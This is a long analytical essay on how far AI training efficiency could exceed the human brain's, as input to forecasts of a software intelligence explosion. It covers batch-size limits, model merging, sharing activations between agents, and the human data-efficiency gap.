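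Forethought raises a related point against its own multiplier. Evolution shaped the brain's hardware and learning algorithm together, so they suit each other. AI could adapt only the algorithm during a software intelligence explosion, because the hardware would be fixed. This is a handicap for any method that needs analogue settling or memory next to every processor. It matters less for methods like today's, since researchers have spent years choosing algorithms that run well on the chips they have. Al Mubasher and Awad see this fit with existing chips as a reason backpropagation has stayed dominant.

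### Blind search

The separate multiplier of 3 to 30 times for fundamental improvements is based on evolution's lack of foresight. Evolution works through small changes, each of which has to leave the animal able to survive. Forethought's example is a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. The nerve grew longer with the neck, and no small mutation could reroute it. The brain's learning algorithm might contain similar inefficiencies.

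The giraffe is only limited evidence for this. A few metres of surplus nerve do the animal little harm, so there was little pressure to remove them. A flaw that wasted most of an animal's capacity to learn would do far more harm, and any mutation that reduced the waste would spread. The flaws that remain should therefore be either small or impossible to fix one step at a time. Some of the latter could be very large, but we can't infer from the nerve whether they exist.

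Gwern points out that bird brains are much more efficient than primate brains in size and energy, and that some ravens and parrots behave almost as intelligently as chimpanzees. Evolution therefore found a better design in birds than in primates. But the known advantage is in size and energy. It would count towards the multiplier only if ravens learned more than chimpanzees from the same amount of computation, which no one has measured.

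Gwern also notes that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain and that researchers have not found major new mutations behind human intelligence. If so, evolution made people cleverer mainly by adding neurons to an old algorithm. It may have kept that algorithm because it was already hard to improve, or because there was too little time to improve it, since our ancestors have needed abstract reasoning for only a tiny part of the history of brains. An algorithm that evolved for finding food and tracking rivals need not be the best one for AI research, and this seems a stronger reason to expect improvements than the giraffe's nerve.

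### The information in the genome

AI could also write much longer learning algorithms than evolution could. Forethought says that the brain's algorithm cannot exceed about 1e9 bits, because the genome has to encode it. But the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the raw sequence is about 6.2e9 bits, or six times Forethought's limit. The 1e9 figure is therefore not a strict ceiling, though it may be a fair estimate of what matters, since much of the sequence is repetitive or has no known function.

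The difference hardly affects the argument, because storing just one bit for each of the brain's 1e14 synapses would take 16,000 times the capacity of the raw genome. The genome can therefore specify general rules for building a brain and a limited amount of inborn knowledge, but not the settings of individual connections.

The genome still has plenty of room for a learning algorithm. A program that trains a small language model takes about 1,000 lines, not counting general-purpose software libraries. At 50 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is 400,000 bits, less than a thousandth of even the lower figure. The genome's limited size matters only if the best learning algorithms are thousands of times longer than the ones people write. They might be, and an AI could search for algorithms too long for a genome to store. But the successful methods of the past decade have been short,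 so the genome's size by itself is weak evidence for a large gain in learning efficiency.

The genome is a much tighter limit on inborn knowledge. A model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 8e13 bits, about 13,000 times as many as the genome. Forethought suggests that AI could eventually write knowledge directly into a system, as programmers did in the early decades of AI, instead of having the system learn it. A learner that started with 97% of what it needed would have about a thirtieth left to learn, which matches the top of the range.

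When knowledge is written into an AI, the computation that first produced it still counts toward the total computation, as it does with distillation and AI-written training data. Written-in knowledge adds to the headroom over the brain when an AI can derive it with less computation than learning from examples would take, for instance by proving a general rule instead of inferring it from millions of cases.

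## Copying, merging and sharing what has been learned

An AI can also acquire knowledge from another AI. Forethought counts part of this advantage under coordination, the last multiplier on its list, which it puts at 3 to 10 times. "Sharing knowledge" can mean several things: copying a finished model, pooling experience during training, merging separately trained models, or exchanging internal activity instead of words. Some of these save time or money without letting an AI learn more from each FLOP.

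### One training run, many workers

If training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP, as Forethought assumes, and the developer then runs a million copies, training takes 1e22 FLOP per copy. A million human experts would have to learn separately, at 1e24 FLOP each, or 1e30 in total. The AI therefore needs one-hundredth as much training computation per worker as people do, even though its training run takes 10,000 times as much computation as one person's learning. With 10,000 copies, the AI and people would need the same amount per worker.

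Copying does not make the learning itself more efficient, so it adds nothing to the headroom. Training the first copy still takes 1e28 FLOP, and later copies contain no additional knowledge. The developer also has to pay for training again with each new generation of AI, and in a software intelligence explosion each generation would soon be replaced.

Running the copies takes computation too. Forethought assumes that an ASARA running at human speed needs as much computation as a human expert, 1e15 FLOP per second. A million copies would use another 1e28 FLOP in just under four months. The 2023 forecast *What will GPT 2030 look like* estimates that the computation used to train GPT-3 could have run it for about 3,400 years at the speed of human thought, taken as 380 words a minute. Anyone with enough computation to train a large model therefore has enough to run many copies of it. Running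 many copies matters a great deal for the speed of AI research, and Forethought's simulation counts it separately.

### Hinton's contrast between brains and digital copies

Copies can also keep learning separately and then share the results. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, contrasts this with learning in analogue hardware such as the brain. A digital network's weights work the same way on any suitable chip, so thousands of copies can each study different data and average what they learn. In analogue hardware, the learned connections depend on the quirks of one device. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Another learner can acquire that knowledge only by imitating the first one's outputs, as in education, which Hinton describes as slow and painful.

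Geoffrey Hinton says in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. A person would need about 3,000 years to pass on that much at 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for human thought and action. But a trillion bits of changes to a network can contain far less than a trillion bits of knowledge. Most of what one copy sends after a single experience is noise, which is why averaging helps only at first.

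### The critical batch size

Ordinary training already pools experience. The training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights (its gradient), and applies the average. One chip can process the whole batch, or a thousand copies of the network can process a thousandth each, with the same result. So pooling experience across copies helps as much as using a larger batch does.

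McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain how that benefit runs out. One example's gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, and averaging over B examples divides the variance of the noise by B. While noise dominates, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress from each update. Once the average is close to the true gradient, doubling it again changes almost nothing. The change happens at around the noise scale, which in its simplest form is

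B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

where G is the gradient over all the data and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients of single examples. For a whole training run, the trade-off is

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest updates that could reach a given level of performance with batches of any size, and E_min is the fewest examples that could. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Training with batches x times that size takes (1 + 1/x) × S_min updates and (1 + x) × E_min examples.

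| Batch size compared with the critical size | Updates compared with the minimum | Examples compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 times | 101 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 times | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 times | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times | 1.01 | 101 |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum data. It also takes twice the minimum computation, because a given network needs about the same computation for every example. Pooling therefore shortens training but does not improve learning per FLOP. In one image-recognition project, raising the batch from 256 to 8,192 images cut training from 29 hours on 8 chips to one hour on 256 chips, with the same accuracy. Total chip time rose slightly, from 232 to 256 hours.

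The formula also implies that the most efficient batch is a single example. In real training, the most efficient batch can be larger, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a different law that allows for this. Some pooling may therefore save computation, but developers already get this saving because they train with large batches.

### How many copies can learn at once

McCandlish's team found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 images, for a network that compresses and reconstructs small pictures, to at least 10 million observations, for one that plays the video game Dota 2. The critical size usually grows by a factor of ten or more during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the network improves and it takes more examples to pick it out from the noise. Harder and more varied tasks also tend to have larger critical sizes, which would help in training one AI on a wide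 range of experience.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested larger batches directly instead of estimating the limit from the noise. They took snapshots of language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, continued training each with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest one that did not noticeably raise the loss. This limit started near zero, rose quickly during training and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. When they enlarged the batch in stages as the limit rose, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates. The noise scale had underestimated the limit by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) likewise treats the noise scale as a useful intuition and not an exact estimate.

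The limit on batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and defined the critical batch size as the size at which training needs 20% more data than with an efficient small batch. Making the network ten times larger multiplied the critical batch size by only 1.2 when the amount of data stayed the same, but by about 3 when the data grew in proportion to the network. Below the limit, batch size hardly matters. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best loss by at most 0.004.

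*What will GPT 2030 look like* expects at least a million copies to learn in parallel at human speed, gaining about 2,500 years of experience a day. It notes that batches in the millions are already routine and concludes that even extreme parallelism should do little harm. At 380 words a minute, a million copies would process about 8 million tokens a second. They would fill a batch of 17 million tokens every two seconds, so they would have to combine their updates about 43,000 times a day.

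If they combined their gradients only once a day, nearly all of the experience would be wasted. In McCandlish's model, an update at the critical size makes half as much progress as one from unlimited data. So a single update from a whole day of experience would improve the model at most twice as much as an update from two seconds of it. This calculation is rough because Merrill's team defined the limit differently, but the conclusion would hold even if the true critical size were a hundred times larger.

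Pooling has a similar limit when models practise on problems with checkable answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics. With a suitable learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the model learned equally well per attempt in batches of about 500 to 8,000 attempts, but not in batches of 16,000 or 33,000. Larger batches cut the time to reach a target by up to 29% on the same chips, because chips generate text more efficiently when they process many attempts at once. That saves money, but each attempt still takes about as many FLOP as before. When the learning rate was left unchanged, doubling the batch size made the model need 67% more attempts.

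### Lessons that have to come in order

The order of examples matters a lot in a human education, but the batch formula largely ignores it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* how long it would take to train an AI that learned as people do. AlphaStar, a game-playing program, used 1e23 FLOP in 14 days of training. At that rate, the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime would take 140 days, about 80 times faster than real time. This assumes that a brain-like algorithm would be as easy to divide between chips as AlphaStar's.

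The time could fall much further if copies of an AI could learn different things at once and then be merged. Byrnes imagines ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old, each doing something different for an hour. For example, one reads about trucks, another watches a baking programme, and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. He thinks most machine-learning researchers would say that a developer could then combine them into one model as good as if it had done all ten things in turn. He thinks most biologists would disagree, and he places himself in between. Some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation before more advanced mathematics. But if the subjects are different enough and the copies merge often enough, he is cautiously optimistic that a model could gain 30 years of experience in less than 30 years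 of sequential learning, though he does not know whether it would take 15 years or two.

A commenter replied that animals are no evidence against this, since no animal could split and merge itself whether or not its learning algorithm would allow it. This is fair, but it supports only the possibility of parallel learning. Suppose the longest chain of prerequisites in an education takes five years. Six copies could then at best finish 30 years of learning in five, and adding more copies would not shorten that time. The six copies would also use as much computation as one copy learning for 30 years.

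Developers could also collect what the copies experience and train the next model on it. In the online discussion of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a reader suggested that a million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, about 19,000 years in total, for its successor to learn from. Byrnes doubted that this would lead to lasting progress, because each successor would learn the previous model's mistakes as facts and the models would get worse over many rounds. Another commenter pointed out that, ideally, a model trained on unlimited samples of its own unfiltered text would not change, because it is already the best possible predictor of that text. Any improvement has to come from something else, such as experiments, checks by people or longer thought. The first reader had something like that in mind and compared it to turning lab notebooks into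 textbooks before giving them to students.

### Merging networks that trained apart

Instead of combining their updates every two seconds, copies could each learn alone for a day or a month and then merge. The simplest method is to average their weights. A more flexible one uses task vectors, the changes that training has made to each copy. If all copies start from weights θ₀ and copy i ends at θᵢ, its task vector is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and the merged model is

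θ = θ₀ + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + … + cₙτₙ

The numbers c₁ to cₙ set how strongly to apply each copy's changes. If they are all 1/n, the result is the plain average of the copies.

If copies start from the same weights and each takes one step of simple gradient descent, merging them by averaging their weights gives exactly the same network as pooling their gradients by averaging. After many steps, the two methods are no longer equivalent, because each copy calculates its gradients from different weights.

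Two skills can interfere when they need different values of the same weight. For example, if the loss is 9(w − 1)² on the first skill and w² on the second, the first specialist learns w = 1 and the second learns w = 0. Their average, w = 0.5, gives a total loss of 2.5, which is worse than the first specialist's total of 1.0. Training one network on both skills would have found w = 0.9, with a total loss of 0.9. Averaging counts both specialists equally, although this weight matters far more to the first skill. If the two specialists had changed different weights, adding their task vectors at full strength would have preserved both skills.

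The number of copies also matters. Averaging a million copies shrinks a change that only one of them made to a millionth of its size. Adding the changes at full strength preserves it, but also adds up the copies' incidental changes. If these are independent and equally large, their sum grows with the square root of the number of copies, so it is about 3 times as large as one copy's for ten copies and 1,000 times as large for a million. Adding therefore suits a few copies that have learned different lessons, while averaging is better for copies that have learned the same lesson from different examples, because the lesson survives and the incidental changes shrink.

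The copies also need a common starting point. Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so a neuron that detects edges in one might be in the same position as a neuron that detects colours in the other. Averaging these networks weight by weight mixes unrelated functions.

Merging takes only a few operations per weight, but the specialists still have to be trained. Ten specialists that each learn from D tokens use 10 × 6ND FLOP, the same as one network of the same size that learns from all 10D tokens. Merging lets the specialists train without constant communication and lets developers combine skills from networks they have already trained. It would be more efficient per FLOP than joint training only if the merged network were better than the jointly trained one, and interference makes it more likely to be worse.

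Averaging weights does improve training efficiency in one case. Zhang and colleagues kept a running average of a network's weights during a single training run at a constant learning rate, and the averaged network learned more efficiently than one without averaging. The successive versions of the network are similar, so they interfere little with each other when averaged, and averaging removes some of the noise from recent updates. But the gain only matched that from the usual method of lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, so averaging is another way to get a gain that standard training already has.

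### Activations in place of words

Copies can also share information from their current computation without changing their weights. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model then picks the next token and discards most of that detail. Forethought bases its coordination multiplier on the idea that AIs could pass these lists to one another, or that copies could share them directly.

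A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while a list of 8,192 activations, stored at 16 bits each, holds 131,072 bits, more than 8,000 times as many. However, identical copies that read the same text compute the same activations, so sending the activations adds no information beyond the text. It only saves the second copy from having to process the text itself.

That does save computation when many copies need the same document. If duplicated reading takes up a fraction f of all their work, having one copy read for everyone reduces the total by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). A threefold saving requires two-thirds of the work to be duplicated reading, and a tenfold saving requires nine-tenths. Forethought lists better storage of activations, for agents that reread the same text, among the ways to run AI more efficiently. This saves computation in running a trained model,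 not in training it.

AIs could also communicate better by sharing activations. Activations depend on everything the sender has processed, so they may convey uncertainty or half-finished ideas that a written summary leaves out. Copies of the same network could use one another's activations fairly directly, but models with different weights would need some way to translate them.

### Teams of agents

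A team of AI agents learns or works more efficiently than a single agent only if it does better with the same total computation. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 20% of attempts and a program can check the answers. Ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, whether ten agents make one attempt each or one agent makes all ten, so the team only saves time. To do better per FLOP, the agents have to save more computation by helping one another than they use to communicate.

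The computation needed to share written reports can grow quickly as a team adds agents. Suppose each agent processes 50,000 tokens of its own work and writes a 5,000-token report for all the others to read. With ten agents, reading the reports nearly doubles the number of tokens processed. With 100 agents, it multiplies the number by about 11. If the agents could use each other's activations instead of reading the reports, they would avoid most of this extra processing. A gain of 3 to 10 times then corresponds to a team of about 20 to 90 agents that all read every report.

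But human organisations rarely work like that. If one coordinator reads all 100 reports and sends everyone a 5,000-token summary, communication adds only about 20% to the work. Sharing activations could then make the team at most 1.2 times as efficient. So Forethought's range is plausible if the baseline is a badly organised team, but much less plausible if it is a well-organised one, unless activations also convey information that words cannot.

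Forethought's simulation already includes a penalty for working in parallel, which could cover poor coordination. In the simulation, the useful labour of a group of researchers grows with their number to the power of 0.6. Thirty researchers then count as 7.7, so perfect coordination could multiply their output by at most 3.9. A million count as about 4,000, so it could multiply theirs by at most 250. On this model, the gain from coordination depends heavily on team size, which the range of 3 to 10 doesn't account for. Poor communication is also only part of the penalty, since some research has to wait for earlier results however well the researchers understand each other. And the gain would be in the pace of research, so it is doubtful whether it belongs in a product of gains for a single learner.

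### Teaching, writing and specialisation

People share knowledge less directly, but they do not each need to know everything. A surgeon and an accountant at the same hospital can rely on each other without learning each other's jobs. Copies of an AI start with the same broad knowledge, which makes it easier for them to understand one another, but they also start with the same gaps and mistakes. As a result, a million identical copies may all miss an error that someone in a group of a million people who have studied different things would notice.

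Writing also lets one person's discovery reach millions, although each reader has to spend time and computation to learn it. AIs can write too, but for now they learn less from a single text than people do. Forethought points out that today's models mastered the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it, not from the original paper. A few papers by an AI about a new technique would not replace that material. The AI would have to produce a similarly varied collection of examples, or practise the technique itself.

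Copies could do that practice in parallel. Forethought thinks AI will eventually master new techniques much better than people, who can never have ten years' experience with something just invented. With 3,650 copies, an AI could gain ten years of experience in a day, if the lessons did not have to be learned in order. This would still take ten years' worth of computation, and the copies would have to pool what they learned before any one of them had all ten years of experience.

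## What human learners do better than AI

People can often learn a new technique from a few papers, whereas today's AI needs many examples. The other part of Forethought's headroom is the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and the brain, which comes from advantages like this. The midpoint, 4 OOMs, comes from dividing the 1e28 FLOP for training ASARA by the 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime. This estimate assumes that the trained ASARA does as much useful work per FLOP as a human expert.

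The comparison needs this condition because an AI can make up for poor learning by thinking longer. If ASARA used ten times the brain's computation on every task, it would have learned less than the expert, and the gap would be larger than 4 OOMs.

### Training compute in 2026

Nobody has built an ASARA, so 1e28 is a guess about a future system. Recent models have used much less. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, such as Mythos, could still have used more. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Mythos may be among the first models large enough to make full use of 1e27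 FLOP. The estimate assumes about 1.2 trillion active parameters (those used for any one token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter.

None of these models can do all the work of AI research, so ASARA may well need more computation than they did. At the fourfold yearly growth that Kim's team gave for pretraining, going from 1e26 to 1e28 FLOP would take a little over three years. Epoch AI calculated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that data centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were discussing for 2030, could support runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The premise is therefore reasonable if ASARA arrives around 2030. If better software brings ASARA sooner, training it may take less computation.

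| Computation to train ASARA (FLOP) | Gap to human learning (OOMs) | Total with 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | 2 | 6 to 12 |
| 1e27 | 3 | 7 to 13 |
| 1e28 | 4 | 8 to 14 |
| 1e29 | 5 | 9 to 15 |

The last row is the estimate in the current version of the research note by Davidson and colleagues. A smaller training run would be a sign of faster progress, but it lowers the total because the effective limits don't change. An ASARA trained with only 1e26 FLOP has already covered 2 of the OOMs that one trained with 1e28 FLOP would still have left.

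### The gap in data

Humans' advantage over AI looks larger in data efficiency than in computational efficiency. Davidson says in his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks that today's language models learn from about 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime.

But the brain uses far more computation per word. Dividing 1e24 FLOP by the roughly 200 million words a person hears and reads by adulthood gives 5e15 FLOP per word. An ASARA trained with 1e28 FLOP on 100 trillion tokens would use 1e14 FLOP per token. The person would need 500,000 times less data but use 50 times more computation per word, and so would need 10,000 times less computation in total, the same 4 OOMs as before. Compared with a model trained with 1e26 FLOP on 40 trillion tokens, the person would need 200,000 times less data but use 2,000 times more computation per word, leaving a gap of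 only 2 OOMs. These figures crudely attribute all of the brain's computation to language. Still, much of the human advantage in data may come from using more computation on each experience, and that part doesn't count as training efficiency.

Driving is a popular example of the gap. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting 16 years of physical experience, the teenager uses at least 3 to 4 orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. Mileages from a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong allow a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million and 330 million hours. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so Waymo's cars have about 70 times a teenager's experience and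 Tesla's about 3,600 times.

Only Tesla's figure supports the podcast's claim. However, Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and miles driven are not the same as miles used for training. The choice of what to count for the human affects the ratios more, since counting only the 20 hours of practice would make both almost 5,000 times larger.

The BabyLM Challenge removes most of the difference in data between human learners and language models. Its main tracks allow at most 10 million or 100 million words, while current language models typically train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The fourth edition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the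 standard rules allow ten passes over the text but set no limit on FLOP. The contest therefore measures sample efficiency, and a winning model could be very inefficient per FLOP.

The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, with the choice of hidden words changing during training. Other strong entries combined filling in gaps with predicting the next word. Both approaches create more exercises from the same sentences. Training models on the kind of language children hear has helped less. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a finding that training on speech addressed to children does not consistently improve a model's grammar in English, French or German.

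BabyLM provides limited evidence about the gap that matters for ASARA, because its main tracks mostly test grammar. A network could master grammar from 100 million words and still need trillions to reason about science as well as a person does.

Tests in unfamiliar settings suggest that much of people's speed comes from what they already know. The LessWrong essay describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognise ladders, keys or monsters. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 with the main visual cues all masked, and many explored almost at random. On a smaller version of the game, most of these changes barely affected a learning program driven by curiosity, which had never used such knowledge. Familiar cues therefore made people at least ten times faster in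 this game. Their prior knowledge as a whole probably helped even more, because players of the disguised game still understood space, cause and effect, and the persistence of objects.

### Evolution as prior training

One explanation for the human advantage is that evolution did much of the training in advance. The Dwarkesh Podcast replies that the genome is far too small to hold a trained model's parameters, and suggests that evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions (the measures that learning optimizes). It adds that prior training can't explain why models still need so much data for each new skill after pretraining, when an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

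A small set of inborn goals could still help people learn much more efficiently. Adam Marblestone, a guest on the podcast, has suggested that drives such as curiosity and the wish for social approval direct people towards useful experience. The LessWrong essay cites machine-learning programs that were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations and went on to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, including games where points are rare. Curiosity may be simple to copy, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to tune the full set of human drives, and developers might need a lot of computation to find a substitute.

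Whether evolution's work should count towards the brain's 1e24 FLOP depends on what evolution supplied. If evolution mainly supplied a learning algorithm, its trials are comparable to AI researchers' experiments. The 1e28 FLOP for ASARA covers one training run and excludes the research that led to it, so it is consistent to exclude evolution too. Inborn knowledge would be a reason to count evolution, since it replaces some training, but the genome can hold little of it.

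### Senses, choices, memory and imagination

A child also receives far more than words. The LessWrong essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 1.2e7 bits per second of distinct information, or 2.4e15 bits over the 2e8 seconds a child is awake before the age of 12. A language model trained on 40 trillion tokens of text, at 4 bits each, receives 1.6e14 bits. By this count, the child receives 15 times as much information.

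People born blind have normal intelligence, which counts against this explanation. Byrnes recalls that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, though he had not checked the figure and says that how to calculate it is controversial. If the figure is right, a blind child receives at most 2.4e13 bits, about a seventh of the amount in the text collection. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the images and video that frontier models train on. Rich sensory input therefore probably explains little of the human advantage in general intelligence, though it may matter more for driving.

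People also choose much of what they learn. They look up what they don't know and get their own mistakes corrected, while a model in pretraining reads whatever comes next. The gain from choosing could be large. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a scale of 1,000 steps where a switch turns on. A learner that tests the middle of the remaining range each time needs 10 tests, while one that tests at random needs around 2,000 to narrow the range as far on average. Few real subjects divide so neatly, but choosing well saves computation as well as data, so it would count as a gain in training efficiency.

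AI already gets some of this advantage when it learns from its own attempts. A commenter on the LessWrong essay expects the shift towards such practice to make training more efficient. So far it still needs a great deal of data, apparently because the model learns so little from each mistake. The Dwarkesh Podcast points out that a student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has a model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

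Humans are also better at continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills while working. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so it retains what it works out only while that remains in the text it can see. Models learn quickly from that text. The LessWrong essay notes that a model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or new software after reading the manual once. Davidson agrees that this in-context learning is much more sample-efficient than training, but he considers it less flexible than human learning and limited to shorter periods.

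Continual learning is better seen as a result of sample efficiency than as its cause. If a developer updated today's models' weights after every working day, the models would still learn little from each day's experience. According to the LessWrong essay, a real solution will probably need far more computation per experience, to update a model of the world, imagine what might have happened and replay old events.

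One commenter suggested that the brain may do something similar by constantly running mental simulations, mostly unconscious and perhaps orders of magnitude faster than real events. Byrnes finds this implausible. He argues that someone replaying a memory or playing chess in their head hardly pays attention to the outside world, so imagined experience replaces real experience more than it adds to it. He would also count a machine's imagined practice. If AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and 40 million imagined ones to become strong, the imagined games would still be important for understanding how it learns.

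Unconscious simulation could explain why people need so little data but not why they need so little computation. The figure of 1e24 FLOP for human lifetime learning covers everything the brain computes, so it already includes any simulated practice.

### How much of the gap is real

According to the LessWrong essay, most of the gap between how much data humans and AI need to learn is only apparent. Many comparisons pit an adult with two decades of experience against an untrained network. AI companies have also had little reason to use less data while new text was cheap.

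For driving, the essay attributes much of AI's disadvantage to hardware. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. A car's network is far too small for the billions of miles of driving data it learns from, and a larger one might learn to drive from much less. The Chinchilla limit, under which a larger network can cut the data needed by at most a factor of 7 to 9, does not apply here because it assumes a network that starts at the best size for its data.

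Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving with all the data Waymo has collected. He proposes a fairer test in which a general learning algorithm first spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, to match a teenager's upbringing, and then gets 30 hours in real cars. He says no known algorithm would become a competent driver this way, and that if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

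The essay's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 had a 60% chance of driving as well as a person after about two years of varied real driving. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times as long as a teenager practices but less than a fifth of the time the teenager has spent awake before starting to practice. The author also conceded that researchers still lack some ideas, particularly about how to build models of the world that help with new situations.

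Byrnes's test is better because it holds the data fixed. But companies that can collect driving data from their customers' cars have little reason to run it, so the lack of a system that passes is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be.

The two also disagree about computation, which matters more for the headroom. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on a single gaming chip. According to the essay, the computation needed is unlikely to be within 3 OOMs of that. If such a chip does 1e14 FLOP per second and trains for ten years, it uses about 3e22 FLOP, which is 5.5 OOMs below ASARA's 1e28. If training takes 3 OOMs more computation, the gap is 2.5 OOMs. The difference between the two views therefore covers most of Forethought's range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

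The essay's main reason is that most ways of saving data use extra computation. In one method, a model learns to write new documents related to those in its training collection, and developers then train on the original and new documents together. This achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought, but the developers also had to find related documents, train the document-writing model and generate the text.

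Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 160 million tokens of non-language patterns generated by simple artificial rules. The network then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. That is a gain in training efficiency, though a small one compared with 4 orders of magnitude.

### Adding or subtracting the human advantages

If AI can acquire what makes people efficient learners, those advantages are headroom below the human level, and their OOMs belong in the total. If it can't, AI keeps a permanent handicap, which we have to subtract from its gains beyond the brain. Suppose the gap is G, the gains beyond the brain are B, and AI can close a share a of the gap. Then

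headroom above ASARA = aG + B

final position relative to the brain = B − (1 − a)G

The table gives the headroom in OOMs, with the final position relative to human training efficiency in brackets.

| Gap | Gains beyond the brain | AI closes all of the gap | Half of it | None of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 (4 above) | 5 (3 above) | 4 (2 above) |
| 4 | 7 | 11 (7 above) | 9 (5 above) | 7 (3 above) |
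| 6 | 10 | 16 (10 above) | 13 (7 above) | 10 (4 above) |
| 6 | 4 | 10 (4 above) | 7 (1 above) | 4 (2 below) |

Forethought's range of 6 to 16 OOMs assumes that AI closes the whole gap. In the middle case, if AI closed none of it, the headroom would fall from 11 OOMs to 7. In the last row, AI would never learn as efficiently as a person, even with 4 OOMs of gains that people can't have.

The human advantages that AI lacks may be worth more than the 4 OOMs by which it trails the brain, because that gap is a net figure. AI already has some advantages over the brain, such as weight sharing and a better balance between network size and data. Suppose these are worth 2 OOMs and are among the 7 OOMs of possible gains beyond the brain. The human advantages AI lacks must then be worth 6 OOMs. If AI never acquired them, it would finish only 1 OOM above the brain, and its headroom would be 5 OOMs.

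The best reason to expect AI to acquire these strengths is that the brain shows such efficient learning is possible. Davidson lists several routes in his essay for Forethought: better training algorithms, in-context learning with a richer memory than text, synthetic data based on a few real examples, and a search for entirely new approaches. He expects some combination to match or beat human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion. But he is unsure whether training from scratch will reach that level, because it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language models have become. The Dwarkesh Podcast also raises doubts that the last few years have brought much improvement of this kind.

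The headroom is measured in FLOP, so an AI that learned from as few words as a person but used 10,000 times as much computation on each word would still belong in the last column.

### The paradigm tax

Even if AI eventually acquires these advantages, it may lack them when a software intelligence explosion begins. Davidson places the start at human parity, when an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Because AI abilities are so uneven, he expects AI to reach parity through numbers, speed and knowledge while still learning poorly from few examples.

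Research would already be speeding up by then. Forethought guesses that people and AI together might supply ten times as much cognitive labour as people alone, because they are good at different things. If labour accounts for half of software progress and computation for the other half, software would improve about 3.2 times (√10) as fast.

Much of what AI knows about AI research comes from human writing about current methods, from billions of lines of human code, and from practice tasks based on existing software. This material becomes less useful as AI invents new network designs, programming languages and ways of organising research. An AI that matched people at using current methods could therefore fall behind them at using the new ones it had invented. Davidson calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax. For example, if it cut the combined labour of people and AI from ten times that of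 people alone to three times, the speed-up would fall from 3.2 to 1.7.

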